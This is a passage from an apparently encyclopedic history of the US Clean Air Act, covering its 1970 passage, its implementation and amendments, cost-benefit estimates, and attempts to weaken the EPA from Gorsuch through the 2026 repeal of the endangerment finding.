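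The two houses had appointed a conference committee to agree on a single text. Just before the elections, its House members accepted the 1975 deadline. Billings wrote that afterwards nobody could quite remember having agreed to it. HEW Secretary Elliot Richardson had meanwhile asked the House side to resist the deadline and the citizen suits, as part of Whitaker's plan to weaken the bill without publicly involving the President.

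The House members then offered to keep the 1975 date if the government could extend it without limit. Muskie asked the Senate staff for compromises, and they came up with four, each giving the industry one more year than the Senate bill. Several tired senators seemed ready to compromise. Muskie refused and said he would rather have no bill. The other senators backed him, eight to zero, and the House members gave way the same day. Most of this story comes from Billings, who admired Muskie, but the published text contains the Senate's deadline with its single one-year extension. Both houses approved it on 18 December.

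Nixon could have killed the bill with a pocket veto, by leaving it unsigned while Congress was away. Ruckelshaus made that harder by praising the bill in a press release on 17 December. Around Christmas two senators from the committee, the Democrat Jennings Randolph and the Republican John Sherman Cooper, went to the White House to plead for it. The budget office preferred signing to repeating the process in 1971. Whitaker told Billings that the bill had slipped behind a radiator in the Oval Office, and that someone had thought of using this as an excuse for not signing it. Nixon signed it on 31 December 1970 and did not invite Muskie. Four months later he told car executives in the Oval Office that his personal views were "extremely pro-business".

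### Speculative augmentation and the politicians' dilemma

The political scientist Charles O. Jones called this kind of lawmaking "speculative augmentation". Normally, he argued, legislators adjust an existing policy within the limits of what is technically possible and what the regulated industry will tolerate. In 1970 they had to guess what an indistinct but apparently angry public would accept, and each guess had to be more than a small step. They were writing a policy to satisfy a majority that already existed, instead of writing one and then looking for support as politicians usually do.

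Jones compared the strength of the three main bills, with one to three plus signs for each provision:

| Provision | Administration | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality standards | + | ++ | ++ |
| State plans | + | ++ | +++ |
| Factories and power plants | + | ++ | +++ |
| Cars | + | ++ | +++ |
| Fuels | ++ | + | ++ |
| Citizen suits | None | None | + |

The scores are Jones's own judgments, but the pattern is clear enough, apart from fuels, where the House bill was weaker than Nixon's.

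Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian explained the escalation in 1985 as a "politicians' dilemma", by analogy with the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Nixon and Muskie each wanted credit for cleaning the air, and each feared that the other would look tougher. An invented example shows the logic. The numbers stand for how much the first politician likes each outcome:

| | Rival backs a moderate law | Rival backs a strict law |
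|---|---|---|
| First politician backs a moderate law | 3 | 1 |
| First politician backs a strict law | 4 | 2 |

The first politician gains by backing the strict law whatever his rival does. It earns him all the credit if the rival is moderate and spares him the blame if the rival is strict. The rival reasons the same way, so both back the strict law and get a payoff of 2, although both would have preferred the moderate law, worth 3.

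Competition for credit explains Muskie's actions in spring 1970 fairly well. He had opposed national standards for years but accepted them within months of Nixon's proposing them, while Nader attacked him for being too weak on pollution. It explains Nixon's actions less well. He made one bid for credit in February, and after that his staff tried to weaken the bill in private while he kept quiet in public. The competition mainly kept him from opposing Muskie openly.

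The theory also implies that Muskie ended up with a stricter law than he wanted. If so, he could easily have weakened it in conference. The elections were over, his colleagues were willing to extend the deadline by a year, and he could have blamed the House, but he refused the extension. He may have come to believe in the deadline, or he may have been thinking of the 1972 presidential race. The record fits either explanation.

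Much of the act's content did not come from presidential rivalry. Neither Eagleton nor Baker was competing with Nixon for the presidency, and both drew on the failure of the 1967 law. The idea of a 1975 deadline was already before the House in June. The basic design, with federal science and state plans, came from the 1967 law. For this reason, the legal scholar Christopher Ahlers has argued that the act was the end of a gradual development that began in 1955. His account fits the design better than it fits the binding orders of 1970.

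Jones's word "speculative" fits the car deadline better than the rest of the act. Congress had plenty of scientific advice about the harm from pollution. *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970 Part I*, by Oreskes, Lanier-Christensen and colleagues, traces reports from the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1965 and a presidential task force on air pollution in 1970, and finds that scientists had briefed Muskie, Baker and Randolph even on carbon dioxide and the climate. When Muskie presented his bill to the Senate, he warned of "irreversible atmospheric and climatic changes". But to judge how soon companies could clean up car exhaust, the senators had only the companies' denials, a few leaked documents and Baker's confidence.

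### What the amendments require

The main part of the act deals with common pollutants and works in four steps:

1. The EPA reviews the science on a pollutant and sets two national standards for how much of it the air may contain. The primary standard protects health, including the health of what Muskie called "the elderly, the young, and the sick". The secondary standard protects such things as crops, water and wildlife.
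2. Each state has nine months to submit an implementation plan, which sets out how it will get its air down to the standard and which sources must cut their emissions.
3. The EPA approves or rejects the plan. If a state does not produce an adequate one, the EPA must write it.
4. The state has three years from approval to meet the primary standard, with up to two more in difficult cases.

The EPA may not consider cost when it sets the standards, but a state may when it decides how to share the burden among factories, power stations and drivers. Under Muskie's compromise on federal power, the federal government decides how clean the air must be and the states decide how to meet that requirement.

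Other parts of the act bypass the states. The EPA regulates especially dangerous pollutants and sets emission limits for major new plants, so a state cannot attract a factory by promising laxer rules. Starting with the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 standards allowed, and the act required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides for 1976. Congress put these numbers in the statute, so the EPA could delay them by one year but not otherwise relax them.

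The penalties ran to $25,000 a day and a year in prison. Cooper had been uneasy about prison, which he thought the state should rarely use. Section 304 lets any person sue a polluter who breaks an emission limit, or sue the EPA administrator for failing to perform a duty that the act does not leave to his discretion. The court can make the losing side pay the costs of the suit. Citizen suits are why the change from "may" to "shall" mattered so much. A citizen can't force the administrator to regulate a pollutant that the act says he "may" regulate, but if the act says he "shall" publish a standard by a certain date, a citizen who has given notice can sue the day after.

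Environmental laws before 1970 were rarely longer than twenty pages and left the details to the agencies' experts. Manheim dislikes the new system, in which, he wrote, Congress became "the sheriff" and the EPA merely served the summonses. Baker and Eagleton would probably have agreed with this description, since they had wanted to limit the agency's freedom to give in to pressure.

### Smog in Los Angeles

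The Los Angeles ozone problem shows the steps in practice. Ozone is the main irritant in the smog that Haagen-Smit had explained. Levels there reached 0.68 parts per million in 1955, nearly nine times the health standard the EPA set in 1971.

California submitted its plan in 1972, but the reductions were too small to meet the standard in time. After a local public interest group went to court, the EPA proposed a replacement plan to reduce pollution from traffic as well as industry. Some of its measures were very unpopular, according to *Cleaning the Air We Breathe*, a history by three former EPA officials (Bachmann, Calkins and Oge, 2016).

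In 1974 the EPA began to let new industry into the region if the company paid for larger cuts in pollution elsewhere, a policy known as offsets. This allowed industry to grow while total pollution fell. But on 211 days that year, the air still exceeded the limit later set by the stricter federal standard of 2008, and the region had no hope of meeting its deadline. After Congress extended the deadline in 1977, the EPA threatened to withhold federal highway money, and in 1984 the California legislature authorized regular smog checks on cars. Another court order forced the EPA to publish a second federal plan, and California responded with its own, which the EPA approved in 1996. The state's cleaner gasoline kept 300 tons of pollutants a day out of the air, as much as removing 3.5 million cars.

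Ozone in the Los Angeles basin has fallen since 1978, even though California's population nearly doubled between 1970 and 2012 and its motor vehicles more than doubled. The region has still not met the federal standard. Bachmann and his co-authors, former EPA managers who might be expected to favor this explanation, credit strong law and aggressive enforcement at every level of government. But their account also shows how much depended on California, which had more staff and longer experience than the EPA and adopted many of its own rules partly to avoid having a federal plan imposed on it.

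### Car deadlines and the 1977 amendments

Car companies asked for their extra year as soon as they could. The EPA refused, because it predicted that the technology would be ready. International Harvester, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler sued, with a National Academy of Sciences study on their side. In 1973 the court ruled that the EPA had to justify its prediction and told it to think again, and Ruckelshaus granted the year. The date for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide then kept moving:

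| Year of decision | Who decided | New date for the full cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Congress | 1975 models |
| 1973 | EPA, after the court ruling | 1976 |
| 1974 | Congress, during the energy crisis | 1977 |
| 1975 | EPA | 1978 |
| 1977 | Congress | 1980 for hydrocarbons, 1981 for carbon monoxide |

Congress also weakened the final limit for nitrogen oxides in 1977. Train, who had to administer the deadlines after Ruckelshaus left, called the original date arbitrary.

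Cars still became cleaner during the delays because weaker interim limits applied. From 1975 manufacturers fitted new cars with catalytic converters, which turn much of the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in exhaust into carbon dioxide and water, and by 1981 they had improved them to reduce nitrogen oxides too. The full cuts therefore came at about the time the Nixon administration had proposed in 1970. But Nixon's date might not have worked as well, because a goal of 1980 could also have slipped by six years. Eagleton had expected something like this when he asked for a date that would put pressure on the companies.

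Many cities also missed the 1975 clean air deadline. The 1977 amendments gave them until 1982, or until 1987 for the hardest cases of ozone and carbon monoxide. Areas that still missed the standards faced bans on new plants and the loss of federal money. Congress also wrote the offset policy into law and told areas with persistent smog to consider regular car inspections.

The 1977 amendments also strengthened the act in one respect, because of a lawsuit by the Sierra Club. To make things easier for the states, the EPA had dropped a rule against letting clean air get dirtier. A company could then have moved its pollution from a dirty city to a clean valley without breaking any standard. In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* the courts held that the act did not allow this, and Congress used the amendments to set detailed limits on how much dirtier clean air could get.

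### The 1990 amendments

By 1990 the weaknesses of the original design were plain, and Congress changed it in several ways:

- It sorted the areas with too much ozone by how bad their air was. Those just over the limit had three years to comply, while Los Angeles, in a class of its own, had twenty. Worse areas had more time but also had to do more.
- It rewrote the rules on hazardous pollutants. The 1970 act had told the EPA to protect health with an ample margin of safety, whatever the cost. This was the strictest wording in the law, and it had led to standards for only seven pollutants in twenty years, because the EPA feared having to close whole industries. Congress now listed 189 pollutants and told the agency to base its limits on what the cleanest plants already achieved.
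- It required large sources to have operating permits that set out all their obligations in one document.
- It created a market to deal with acid rain.

Acid rain comes largely from sulfur dioxide. Power plants in the Midwest released it from tall chimneys, and the wind carried it east. Congress capped total emissions from power plants at about half the 1980 level and divided the total into allowances of one ton each. A plant had to hold one allowance for every ton it emitted. If one plant could cut a ton for $100 and another only for $500, the first could cut an extra ton and sell its spare allowance to the second for $300, leaving each $200 better off. The total stayed under the cap regardless of which plant made the cuts. Sulfur dioxide emissions fell sharply in the 1990s, and Bachmann and his colleagues attribute this to the market.

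### Emissions, benefits and costs

Emissions of the main pollutants had grown for decades and peaked after the 1970 act. By 2016 they had fallen by 70 percent while the economy had more than doubled. Some of the fall would have come without the act, as households and factories kept switching away from coal and some heavy industry moved abroad. Manheim blames the act for that loss of industry, but he relies mainly on timing, which cannot establish the cause because the early 1970s also brought an oil crisis and stronger foreign competition.

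In 1990, Congress told the EPA to estimate the act's benefits and costs. The agency's first report, in 1997, estimated that from 1970 to 1990 the benefits were about $22 trillion and the costs about $0.5 trillion, in 1990 dollars. Its range for the benefits was about $6 trillion to $50 trillion. A 2011 study estimated that by 2020 the 1990 amendments would bring about $2 trillion a year in benefits and cost about $65 billion a year.

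These figures depend heavily on what the EPA assumed would have happened without the law. Its first study assumed that pollution controls would have stayed at their 1970 level for twenty years. But California was already tightening its rules in the 1960s, and other states would probably have done something, so the figures include some improvements that would have happened without the act.

Most of the monetary benefit comes from early deaths avoided, mainly by reducing fine particles. The EPA estimated the number of deaths from studies comparing death rates in cleaner and more polluted places, which may differ in other ways. It valued each death avoided at $4.8 million, regardless of the person's age. Many people who die from air pollution are old or already ill, and critics have argued that counting years of life saved instead would give a much smaller total. The costs are also uncertain,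 because spending on equipment doesn't account for products companies never developed and plants they never built.

Even the low end of the EPA's range of estimated benefits is about ten times the cost, so the errors these objections point to would have to be very large for the costs to exceed the benefits. The totals are less useful for judging any one rule. Removing lead from gasoline did a great deal of good at low cost, which raises the average for the act as a whole.

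## Attempts to weaken the EPA and the Clean Air Act, 1981 to 2026

The EPA and the Clean Air Act have survived three determined attempts to weaken them. Anne Gorsuch, President Ronald Reagan's first head of the agency, led the first between 1981 and 1983. A Republican Congress made the second in 1995, and Donald Trump's second administration began the third in January 2025. None of the three has abolished the agency or repealed the act, but they differ in how far the EPA's capacity and output fell and how soon both recovered.

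### Anne Gorsuch at the EPA

*What Motivates Bureaucrats* (Golden 2000), a study of career officials in the Reagan years, opens with Reagan's remark that somebody now and then has to "get the bureaucracy by the neck and shake it loose". Reagan gave that job at the EPA to Anne Gorsuch, a lawyer and former Colorado legislator who took over in May 1981. (Her son Neil is the Supreme Court justice who took no part in the Utah railway case.) Several of her senior appointees had worked for the industries they now regulated.

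The EPA's staff fell from 13,078 in fiscal 1980 to 10,832 in fiscal 1983, a drop of 17 percent, according to the agency's figures. Its enacted budget fell from $4.7 billion to $3.7 billion while prices rose by about a fifth. The budget totals include grants for city sewage plants, which Congress was cutting anyway, so the staff figures are a better guide to what the agency could do.

Between 1980 and 1982, the number of civil enforcement cases the EPA sent to the Justice Department roughly halved, and Gorsuch reorganized the enforcement staff several times.

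The administration also wanted Congress to loosen the Clean Air Act, but the bills stalled in 1982. Reed (1985), in *Marking Time*, described the whole effort to overhaul the act as futile. The agency reshaped the act by rule instead. In October 1981 it let states treat an entire factory as a single source of pollution, as if it stood under a bubble. A company could install a dirtier boiler without a strict permit if it cut emissions by an equal amount elsewhere on the site. An environmental group sued, and in 1984 the Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. For the next forty years this principle, called *Chevron* deference, helped administrations of both parties defend their environmental rules.

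Gorsuch lost her job over a different program, Superfund, which Congress had created in 1980 to clean up toxic waste dumps. By 1982 House committees suspected that its managers were going easy on some companies and timing grants to help Republican candidates, and they demanded the files. Reagan ordered Gorsuch to withhold some of them, claiming executive privilege, a President's right to keep certain internal papers from Congress. On 16 December 1982 the House voted 259 to 105 to hold her in contempt. The Justice Department refused to prosecute her and sued the House instead, but a judge dismissed the suit in February 1983. Reagan then fired the head of Superfund, who was later convicted of lying to Congress. Gorsuch resigned on 9 March 1983, and the White House gave up the documents.

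Reagan needed a successor whom Congress would trust, so he brought back William Ruckelshaus. The Senate confirmed him 97 to 0. Staff numbers began to rise in fiscal 1984 and passed the 1980 level in 1987. By 1988, Reagan's last full year in office, the agency had 14,442 employees, well above the number he inherited.

### Wood's study of clean air enforcement

Wood (1988), in *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, used the Gorsuch years to test a theory that treats elected politicians as principals and agency officials as their agents. If politicians control budgets and appointments, officials should do what the politicians want, and an agency's work should change when new politicians take control.

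B. Dan Wood, a political scientist then at the University of Houston, tracked the EPA's air enforcement month by month from 1977 to 1985. According to Wikisum's *Wood*, a set of graduate students' notes on his article, he counted how often the agency monitored air pollution and how often it acted to punish violators. He then tested whether either count shifted after three events: Reagan's inauguration in January 1981 and the replacement of senior staff that followed, the start of the reduced fiscal 1982 budget in October 1981, and Gorsuch's resignation in March 1983.

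He used Box-Tiao models, named after the two statisticians who devised them. These separate the effect of a dated event from the ordinary ups and downs of a series. In a simple version,

*yₜ = eₜ + nₜ*, where *eₜ = δeₜ₋₁ + ωIₜ*

Here *yₜ* is the count in month *t*, *nₜ* is what the count would have been without the event, and *eₜ* is the event's effect. *Iₜ* is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The number *ω* is the change in the first month, and *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of one month's effect that carries into the next. For example, if an agency normally makes 100 inspections a month, with *ω* at −20 and *δ* at 0.5, inspections fall to 80 in the first month, 70 in the second and 65 in the third, and settle at 60.

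Enforcement jumped when Reagan took office, apparently because the staff expected cuts and wanted to get as much done as they could. It stayed high for several months under the new managers and fell only when the smaller budget took effect. When Gorsuch resigned, enforcement returned at once to its 1980 level and kept rising. Wood concluded that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency that has ample resources and is eager to use them, and that such an agency can even do the opposite of what they want.

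Earlier studies used yearly totals, which made the EPA look obedient. Wood converted his own data into yearly figures and got the same misleading result. The total for 1981 combines the months when the staff worked harder with the months after the cuts, which hides the staff's resistance.

The October 1981 result is hard to interpret because Congress had approved that budget. The staff may have backed off because they had less money or because they saw that Congress and the president agreed. The jump in early 1981 may partly reflect officials finishing cases they had begun under President Jimmy Carter. The recovery in March 1983 is better evidence for Wood's view, because Ruckelshaus did not take over until May. But a count of actions does not measure how serious they were, and all the data come from the air program, which had an older and clearer law than Superfund.

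The recovery depended on people who were still there, many of whom had been with the agency since it opened.

### The appropriations riders of 1995

In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years. Many of the new members disliked the EPA, and one Republican leader, Tom DeLay of Texas, had run a pest control business and compared the agency to the Gestapo. They could not repeal the Clean Air Act over President Bill Clinton's veto, so they turned to the annual bills that fund the government. These bills can carry riders, which are clauses that often have little to do with a bill's main purpose. The House bill for fiscal 1996 cut the EPA's budget by about a third and included seventeen riders that barred the agency from spending money to enforce rules on wetlands, sewage overflows, toxic emissions from refineries and other matters.

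Under this plan the EPA would have kept its legal existence and lost much of its capacity and output.

Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican from upstate New York, organized opposition to the riders within his party. On 28 July 1995 the House voted 212 to 206 to remove them, with 51 Republicans joining most of the Democrats. The leadership called a second vote three days later, and a 210 to 210 tie put the riders back. In the fall the House reversed itself again and instructed its negotiators to drop them. Clinton vetoed the bill on 18 December, citing the environment among his reasons.

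By then parts of the government had shut down for lack of approved funding, and the EPA had sent most of its staff home. Republicans had expected the pressure to force Clinton to sign, but polls showed that the public mainly blamed Congress. A Republican pollster, Linda DiVall, warned the party that most of its voters did not trust it on the environment. In April 1996 Congress passed a final budget without most of the riders.

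The damage was small. The enacted budget fell by 10 percent, from $7.24 billion to $6.52 billion, and staff fell by 2 percent, from 17,508 to 17,082. Both were back above their 1995 levels by fiscal 1998. The attempt failed partly because its leaders relied on riders. A rider needs a majority every year and the President's signature, and a list of seventeen gave every wavering member something to object to. The riders also made the dispute public, whereas Gorsuch had made most of her changes inside the agency until the contempt vote.

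The same Congress did pass one lasting measure, the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets both houses cancel a recent agency rule by simple majorities and keeps a Senate minority from blocking the vote. Republicans used it in 2025 against the waivers that let California set its own stricter car standards. Whether a waiver counts as a "rule" is still in dispute. A lower court blocked the EPA's attempt to treat the waivers as rules, and at the end of October 2026 the administration was asking the D.C. Circuit to reverse that decision (Goldberg 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*).

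### Money and staff in 2025 and 2026

In his first term, Trump also asked for deep cuts at the EPA, but Congress raised the agency's budget from $8.06 billion in fiscal 2017 to $8.82 billion in fiscal 2018. His second administration asked for deeper cuts and reduced staff without waiting for Congress to respond.

The EPA's budget request for fiscal 2026 was $4.16 billion, which EPA (2025) described as a 54 percent decrease. Lee Zeldin, a former Republican congressman from New York who became administrator in January 2025, had promised to return the core workforce to levels last seen under Reagan. *Trump takes aim at EPA staffing levels, popular programs* (Reilly and Willson, 2025) reported that the administration expected greater use of artificial intelligence to make up some of the difference.

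Congress, where Republicans held both houses, refused most of the cut. The law that Trump signed on 23 January 2026 gave the agency $8.82 billion, about 3.5 percent less than the year before. But by then many of its employees had left through buyouts, early retirement and layoffs. The agency had 16,155 employees when Trump took office and 12,198 in September 2025, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPA Staffing Fact Sheet* (2026). The network, a group of former EPA staff who oppose the cuts, took the second figure from a plan that the agency had sent to the White House. The agency lost about a quarter of its staff in those eight months, a larger loss than in about two years under Gorsuch.

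Other counts differ. Nicole Darnall, a professor at American University, wrote in the Observer that the agency lost about 4,400 people, nearly 24 percent, between January 2025 and January 2026. Those figures imply a starting workforce of more than 18,000, so her count must include people whom the EPA leaves out of its own. The official budget tables use full-time equivalents, in which somebody who works half the year counts as half a person, so they reflect departures late. EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026) lists 15,092 for fiscal 2025 and a planned 12,312 for fiscal 2026.

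All of these counts put the staff close to its mid-1980s level. Zeldin's comparison with Reagan is accurate for that period, but Reagan had added 2,000 people by the time he left office. The agency's workload has also grown since then, partly because of the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990.

Congress had tried to prevent this. The January law ordered the agency to "maintain staffing levels in order to fulfill the mission and statutory obligations", which the Environmental Protection Network calculated would take 15,500 people. But the clause sets no number or deadline, and the agency's operating plan under the same law provides for 12,312 people. A court could enforce an order to publish a standard by 1 May far more easily than an order to have enough staff.

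The gap between funding and staffing is clearest in the EPA's science account. Congress gave the account $744 million for 2026, slightly more than the agency had used from it in 2025, but the number of staff it funded fell from 2,042 to 1,174. Some of those scientists may have moved to jobs funded by another account, though the main program account also lost about 1,000 positions.

For fiscal 2027 the administration has requested $4.2 billion, again less than half of the present budget. The request includes an 83 percent cut in grants to states and tribes. It provides for a staff of 12,500, slightly more than in 2026, rather than a further reduction.

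### Research, enforcement and published data

The Office of Research and Development did most of the EPA's scientific work, somewhat separately from the officials who wrote the rules. In 2025 Zeldin dissolved it, moved some of its work to the program offices, and created a smaller Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions. Graham (2026), in *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*, notes that the new office is part of the Office of the Administrator, whereas the old one was independent. The new arrangement lets a political appointee decide more directly which questions the scientists study, though it does not prove that anybody has altered a finding.

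At a House hearing in June 2026, Democrats said the arrangement put a "muzzle on scientists". The Republican chairman, Scott Franklin of Florida, was politer but also uneasy, saying the agency "must avoid stretching scientific capacity too thin" (Bogardus, 2026, *Democrats use hearing to slam new EPA science office*). The administration sent one career scientist to testify and no political appointee.

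Enforcement is harder to assess, because a case can take years to build and some now in court began under President Joe Biden. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposed to cut enforcement staff by 19 percent. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) reports on an analysis that found the agency in retreat from protecting air and water. Inside Climate News, the nonprofit environmental news outlet that published the article, has been critical of the administration. The reported retreat is consistent with the staffing figures, but measuring its size will take several years of completed cases.

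The agency has also begun to publish less. Mulkey (2026) found in *EPA's cancer-risk data has gone dark* that the agency's latest release of air pollution data lacked the estimates of cancer risk. A resident can still find out which chemicals a nearby plant emits, but would need a toxicologist to work out how dangerous they are.

The EPA plans to close its web archive on 31 December 2026. The archive contains tens of thousands of documents from the 1990s onward, many of which exist nowhere else online. When the agency deleted most of its climate change pages during Trump's first term, the archive kept them available. People who had lived or served at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina with contaminated water, used the archive to check what the agency had found there.

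The Biden administration had already tried to close the archive, announcing its plan in January 2022 and citing the cost. Records later obtained through a request put that cost at about $2 million a year. Historians, librarians and environmental groups protested, and the agency postponed the closure for a year and then dropped the date. Mother Jones reported that the current plan got less notice. The agency says that historical information will remain in its "snapshot" collections, which are saved copies of its website from particular dates. Gretchen Gehrke, who tracks federal environmental data for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, doubts that three snapshots can replace the archive.

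### The endangerment finding

The most far-reaching part of the third attempt concerns a 2009 EPA decision. Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act requires the administrator to set emission standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in his judgment, causes or contributes to air pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. This duty begins only once he has made that judgment.

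In 1999 a group of organizations asked the EPA to apply this section to greenhouse gases. The agency refused, and Massachusetts and others sued. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act. It told the agency to decide on scientific grounds whether they endanger people.

The EPA answered in December 2009 with two findings. First, six greenhouse gases, which it treated as one pollutant, endangered public health and welfare by changing the climate. Second, new vehicles contributed to the problem, because vehicles emitted 4.3 percent of the world's greenhouse gases. The agency conceded that it would usually expect a larger share before regulating a source of local pollution, but it argued that climate change was a global problem with many small contributors, each of which had to do its part. The two findings,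 usually called the endangerment finding, became the legal basis for limits on emissions from cars and trucks and for similar decisions on other sources.

### The administration's case for repeal

Zeldin announced the repeal on 12 February 2026, and the rule took effect on 20 April. It removed the finding for new vehicles and all the greenhouse gas standards that rested on it, back to the 2012 model year. In EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) the agency gave legal reasons and did not claim to have made a new scientific finding. It dropped an argument against the climate science that it had included in its proposal. Its case had three parts:

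1. The best reading of "air pollution" in section 202 covers pollution that harms people who are exposed to it locally or regionally, and it does not cover the effects of gases on the world's climate. The agency says that it understood the act this way as recently as 2008.
2. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes a decision of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to carbon limits on power plants in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), and the agency says that section 202 gives no such permission.
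3. The standards are futile. Even if every vehicle in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases, the effect on global temperature and sea level would be smaller than the margin of error in measuring them.

The agency also relied on *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* deference and told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves. The end of that principle, which Gorsuch's EPA had won in court, has therefore helped an administration that wants to cut regulation.

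The legal grounds for the repeal affect how long it lasts. If the agency had said that the science was weak, a later administrator could have reviewed the science and made the finding again. But if the Supreme Court holds that the act does not cover climate change, no administrator could restore the finding unless Congress amended the act.

*Massachusetts v. EPA* is the obvious difficulty for the agency because it concerned the same section. The Court decided in that case what an "air pollutant" is, so the agency bases its argument on a different phrase, "air pollution". The distinction may seem thin, but the current Court may be more receptive to it, since none of the five justices in the 2007 majority remains.

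A simpler objection to the futility argument is that almost any source of greenhouse gases looks negligible on its own, so the same reasoning would excuse nearly all of them. The agency replies that Congress did not ask it to impose large costs for a benefit nobody could detect. In 2026 it reversed its 2009 view that the small shares were a reason to regulate every source, and treated them as a reason to regulate none.

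Some lawyers who favor lighter regulation doubted that repealing the endangerment finding was wise. *A Conversation about the Endangerment Finding Rescission* (2026), on the mainly libertarian law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, links to an earlier post that called the idea "High-Risk (and Low-Reward)". The administration could have loosened the vehicle standards and left the finding alone. If the administration loses in the Supreme Court, the repeal will have strengthened the 2007 decision.

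### The lawsuits

Seventeen health and environmental organizations, including the American Lung Association and the Sierra Club, sued on 18 February, the day the rule was published. On 19 March, 24 states, ten cities, five counties and several other governments filed a second suit, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. Both cases are in the D.C. Circuit. In April, sixteen groups also asked the EPA to reconsider and called the agency's claim about futility unsupported.

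So far the challengers have argued mainly about procedure. When the EPA proposed the repeal, it relied on a report by the Climate Working Group, five scientists who are skeptical of mainstream climate research. A federal court found that the group had broken transparency laws, and the administration disbanded it. The final rule contains a new analysis of futility. In a motion of 29 July, the challengers said that this analysis rested on "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs" (quoted in Menton, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, 2026). They asked the court to pause the case so that the agency could take public comment on it. Francis Menton, a lawyer and blogger who supports the repeal, thinks the complaint is trivial and the real aim is delay.

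His suspicion is plausible. Challengers normally want a quick ruling, but the worst result for these challengers would be a Supreme Court decision before January 2029 that the act does not cover greenhouse gases. If the case is still open when a Democratic President takes office, a new administrator could withdraw the repeal before the Court rules. But delay also hurts the challengers, since the vehicle standards stay repealed in the meantime.

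The court has moved slowly. On 22 April it set deadlines for preliminary motions and said it would deal with the main briefs only after deciding those motions (Menton, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, 2026). By mid-August it had still not scheduled the briefs, according to a critical post on Watts Up With That?, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026).

On 5 October a panel of the court refused a request from a group of young people to suspend the repeal during the case (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). The refusal does not decide whether the repeal is lawful, because challengers seeking a suspension must show urgent harm as well as a good case. Carmakers can plan new models without greenhouse gas limits while the case continues.

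### Power plants and other rules

The February rule covered only vehicles, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* pointed out. Power plants, which produce about a quarter of the country's greenhouse gases, needed separate action, which Zeldin announced on 14 September 2026. The EPA repealed most of the limits that the Biden administration had set in 2024 and proposed to remove the rest. The proposal would apply reasoning similar to the February rule's, according to The Korea Times' *EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants* (2026), and the agency expects to finish it in 2027.

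The 2024 standards would have required existing coal plants and new gas plants to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 90 percent or capture the same amount, starting in the 2030s. EPA (2026) projects that the repeal will save $310 billion. When the agency issued the standards, it projected that they would prevent 1,200 early deaths in 2035 alone and bring $120 billion in health benefits by 2047, according to KSL's *Trump administration removes climate pollution limits on power plants*. The EPA under Zeldin now says that the plants, which account for about 3 percent of the world's climate pollution, have "no material impact" on the climate.

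Environmental groups have said that they will sue over the repeal of the 2024 standards for power plants, a kind of rule that has never had much direct effect. President Barack Obama's Clean Power Plan of 2015 aimed to cut emissions from power plants by 32 percent from their 2005 level by 2030. Michigan Public's *Trump's EPA repeals pollution limits on fossil fuel power plants* (2026) notes that lawsuits kept the plan from ever taking effect, and that the country reached the target years early anyway because gas, wind and solar power replaced coal. The 2024 standards were still years from their first deadline, so the repeal removed little that the EPA was already doing, though it may have removed much of what the agency would have done in the 2030s.

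The administration has had less success with some smaller changes. In October, D.C. Circuit judges seemed to doubt that the EPA had properly extended the deadlines for oil and gas companies to reduce methane leaks, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*.

### Why the three attempts went differently

| | 1981–83 | 1995–96 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Agency and act intact; bills to loosen the act failed | Agency and act intact; Congress dropped most riders | Agency and act intact; the courts will decide how much the act covers |
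| Staff | Down 17% from 1980 | Down 2% | Down about 25% in eight months |
| Enacted budget | Down 21% from 1980 | Down 10% | Down 3.5% |
| Output | Air enforcement fell from late 1981, recovered from March 1983 | Brief interruption during the shutdown | Greenhouse gas limits repealed, some published data withdrawn |
| What stopped it | House investigations and the contempt vote | Republican moderates and Clinton's veto | Congress refused the budget cut; the rest continues |

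The staff figures in the last column count employees and the earlier ones count full-time equivalents, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

Opponents of the first two attempts had formal powers they could use to resist. In 1982 Democrats controlled the House and could demand documents, and Robert Stafford, the Republican chairman of the Senate environment committee, also criticized Gorsuch. In 1995 Clinton could veto legislation. In 2025 and 2026 one party held the White House and both houses of Congress. Republican members protected the EPA's budget, but nobody with subpoena power tried hard to protect its staff.

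The order of events also mattered. Gorsuch sought cuts through the annual budget, which gave Congress time to notice and gave staff a reason to wait before leaving. Zeldin made his cuts before Congress objected, and by January 2026 lawmakers were voting to fund the salaries of staff who had already left.

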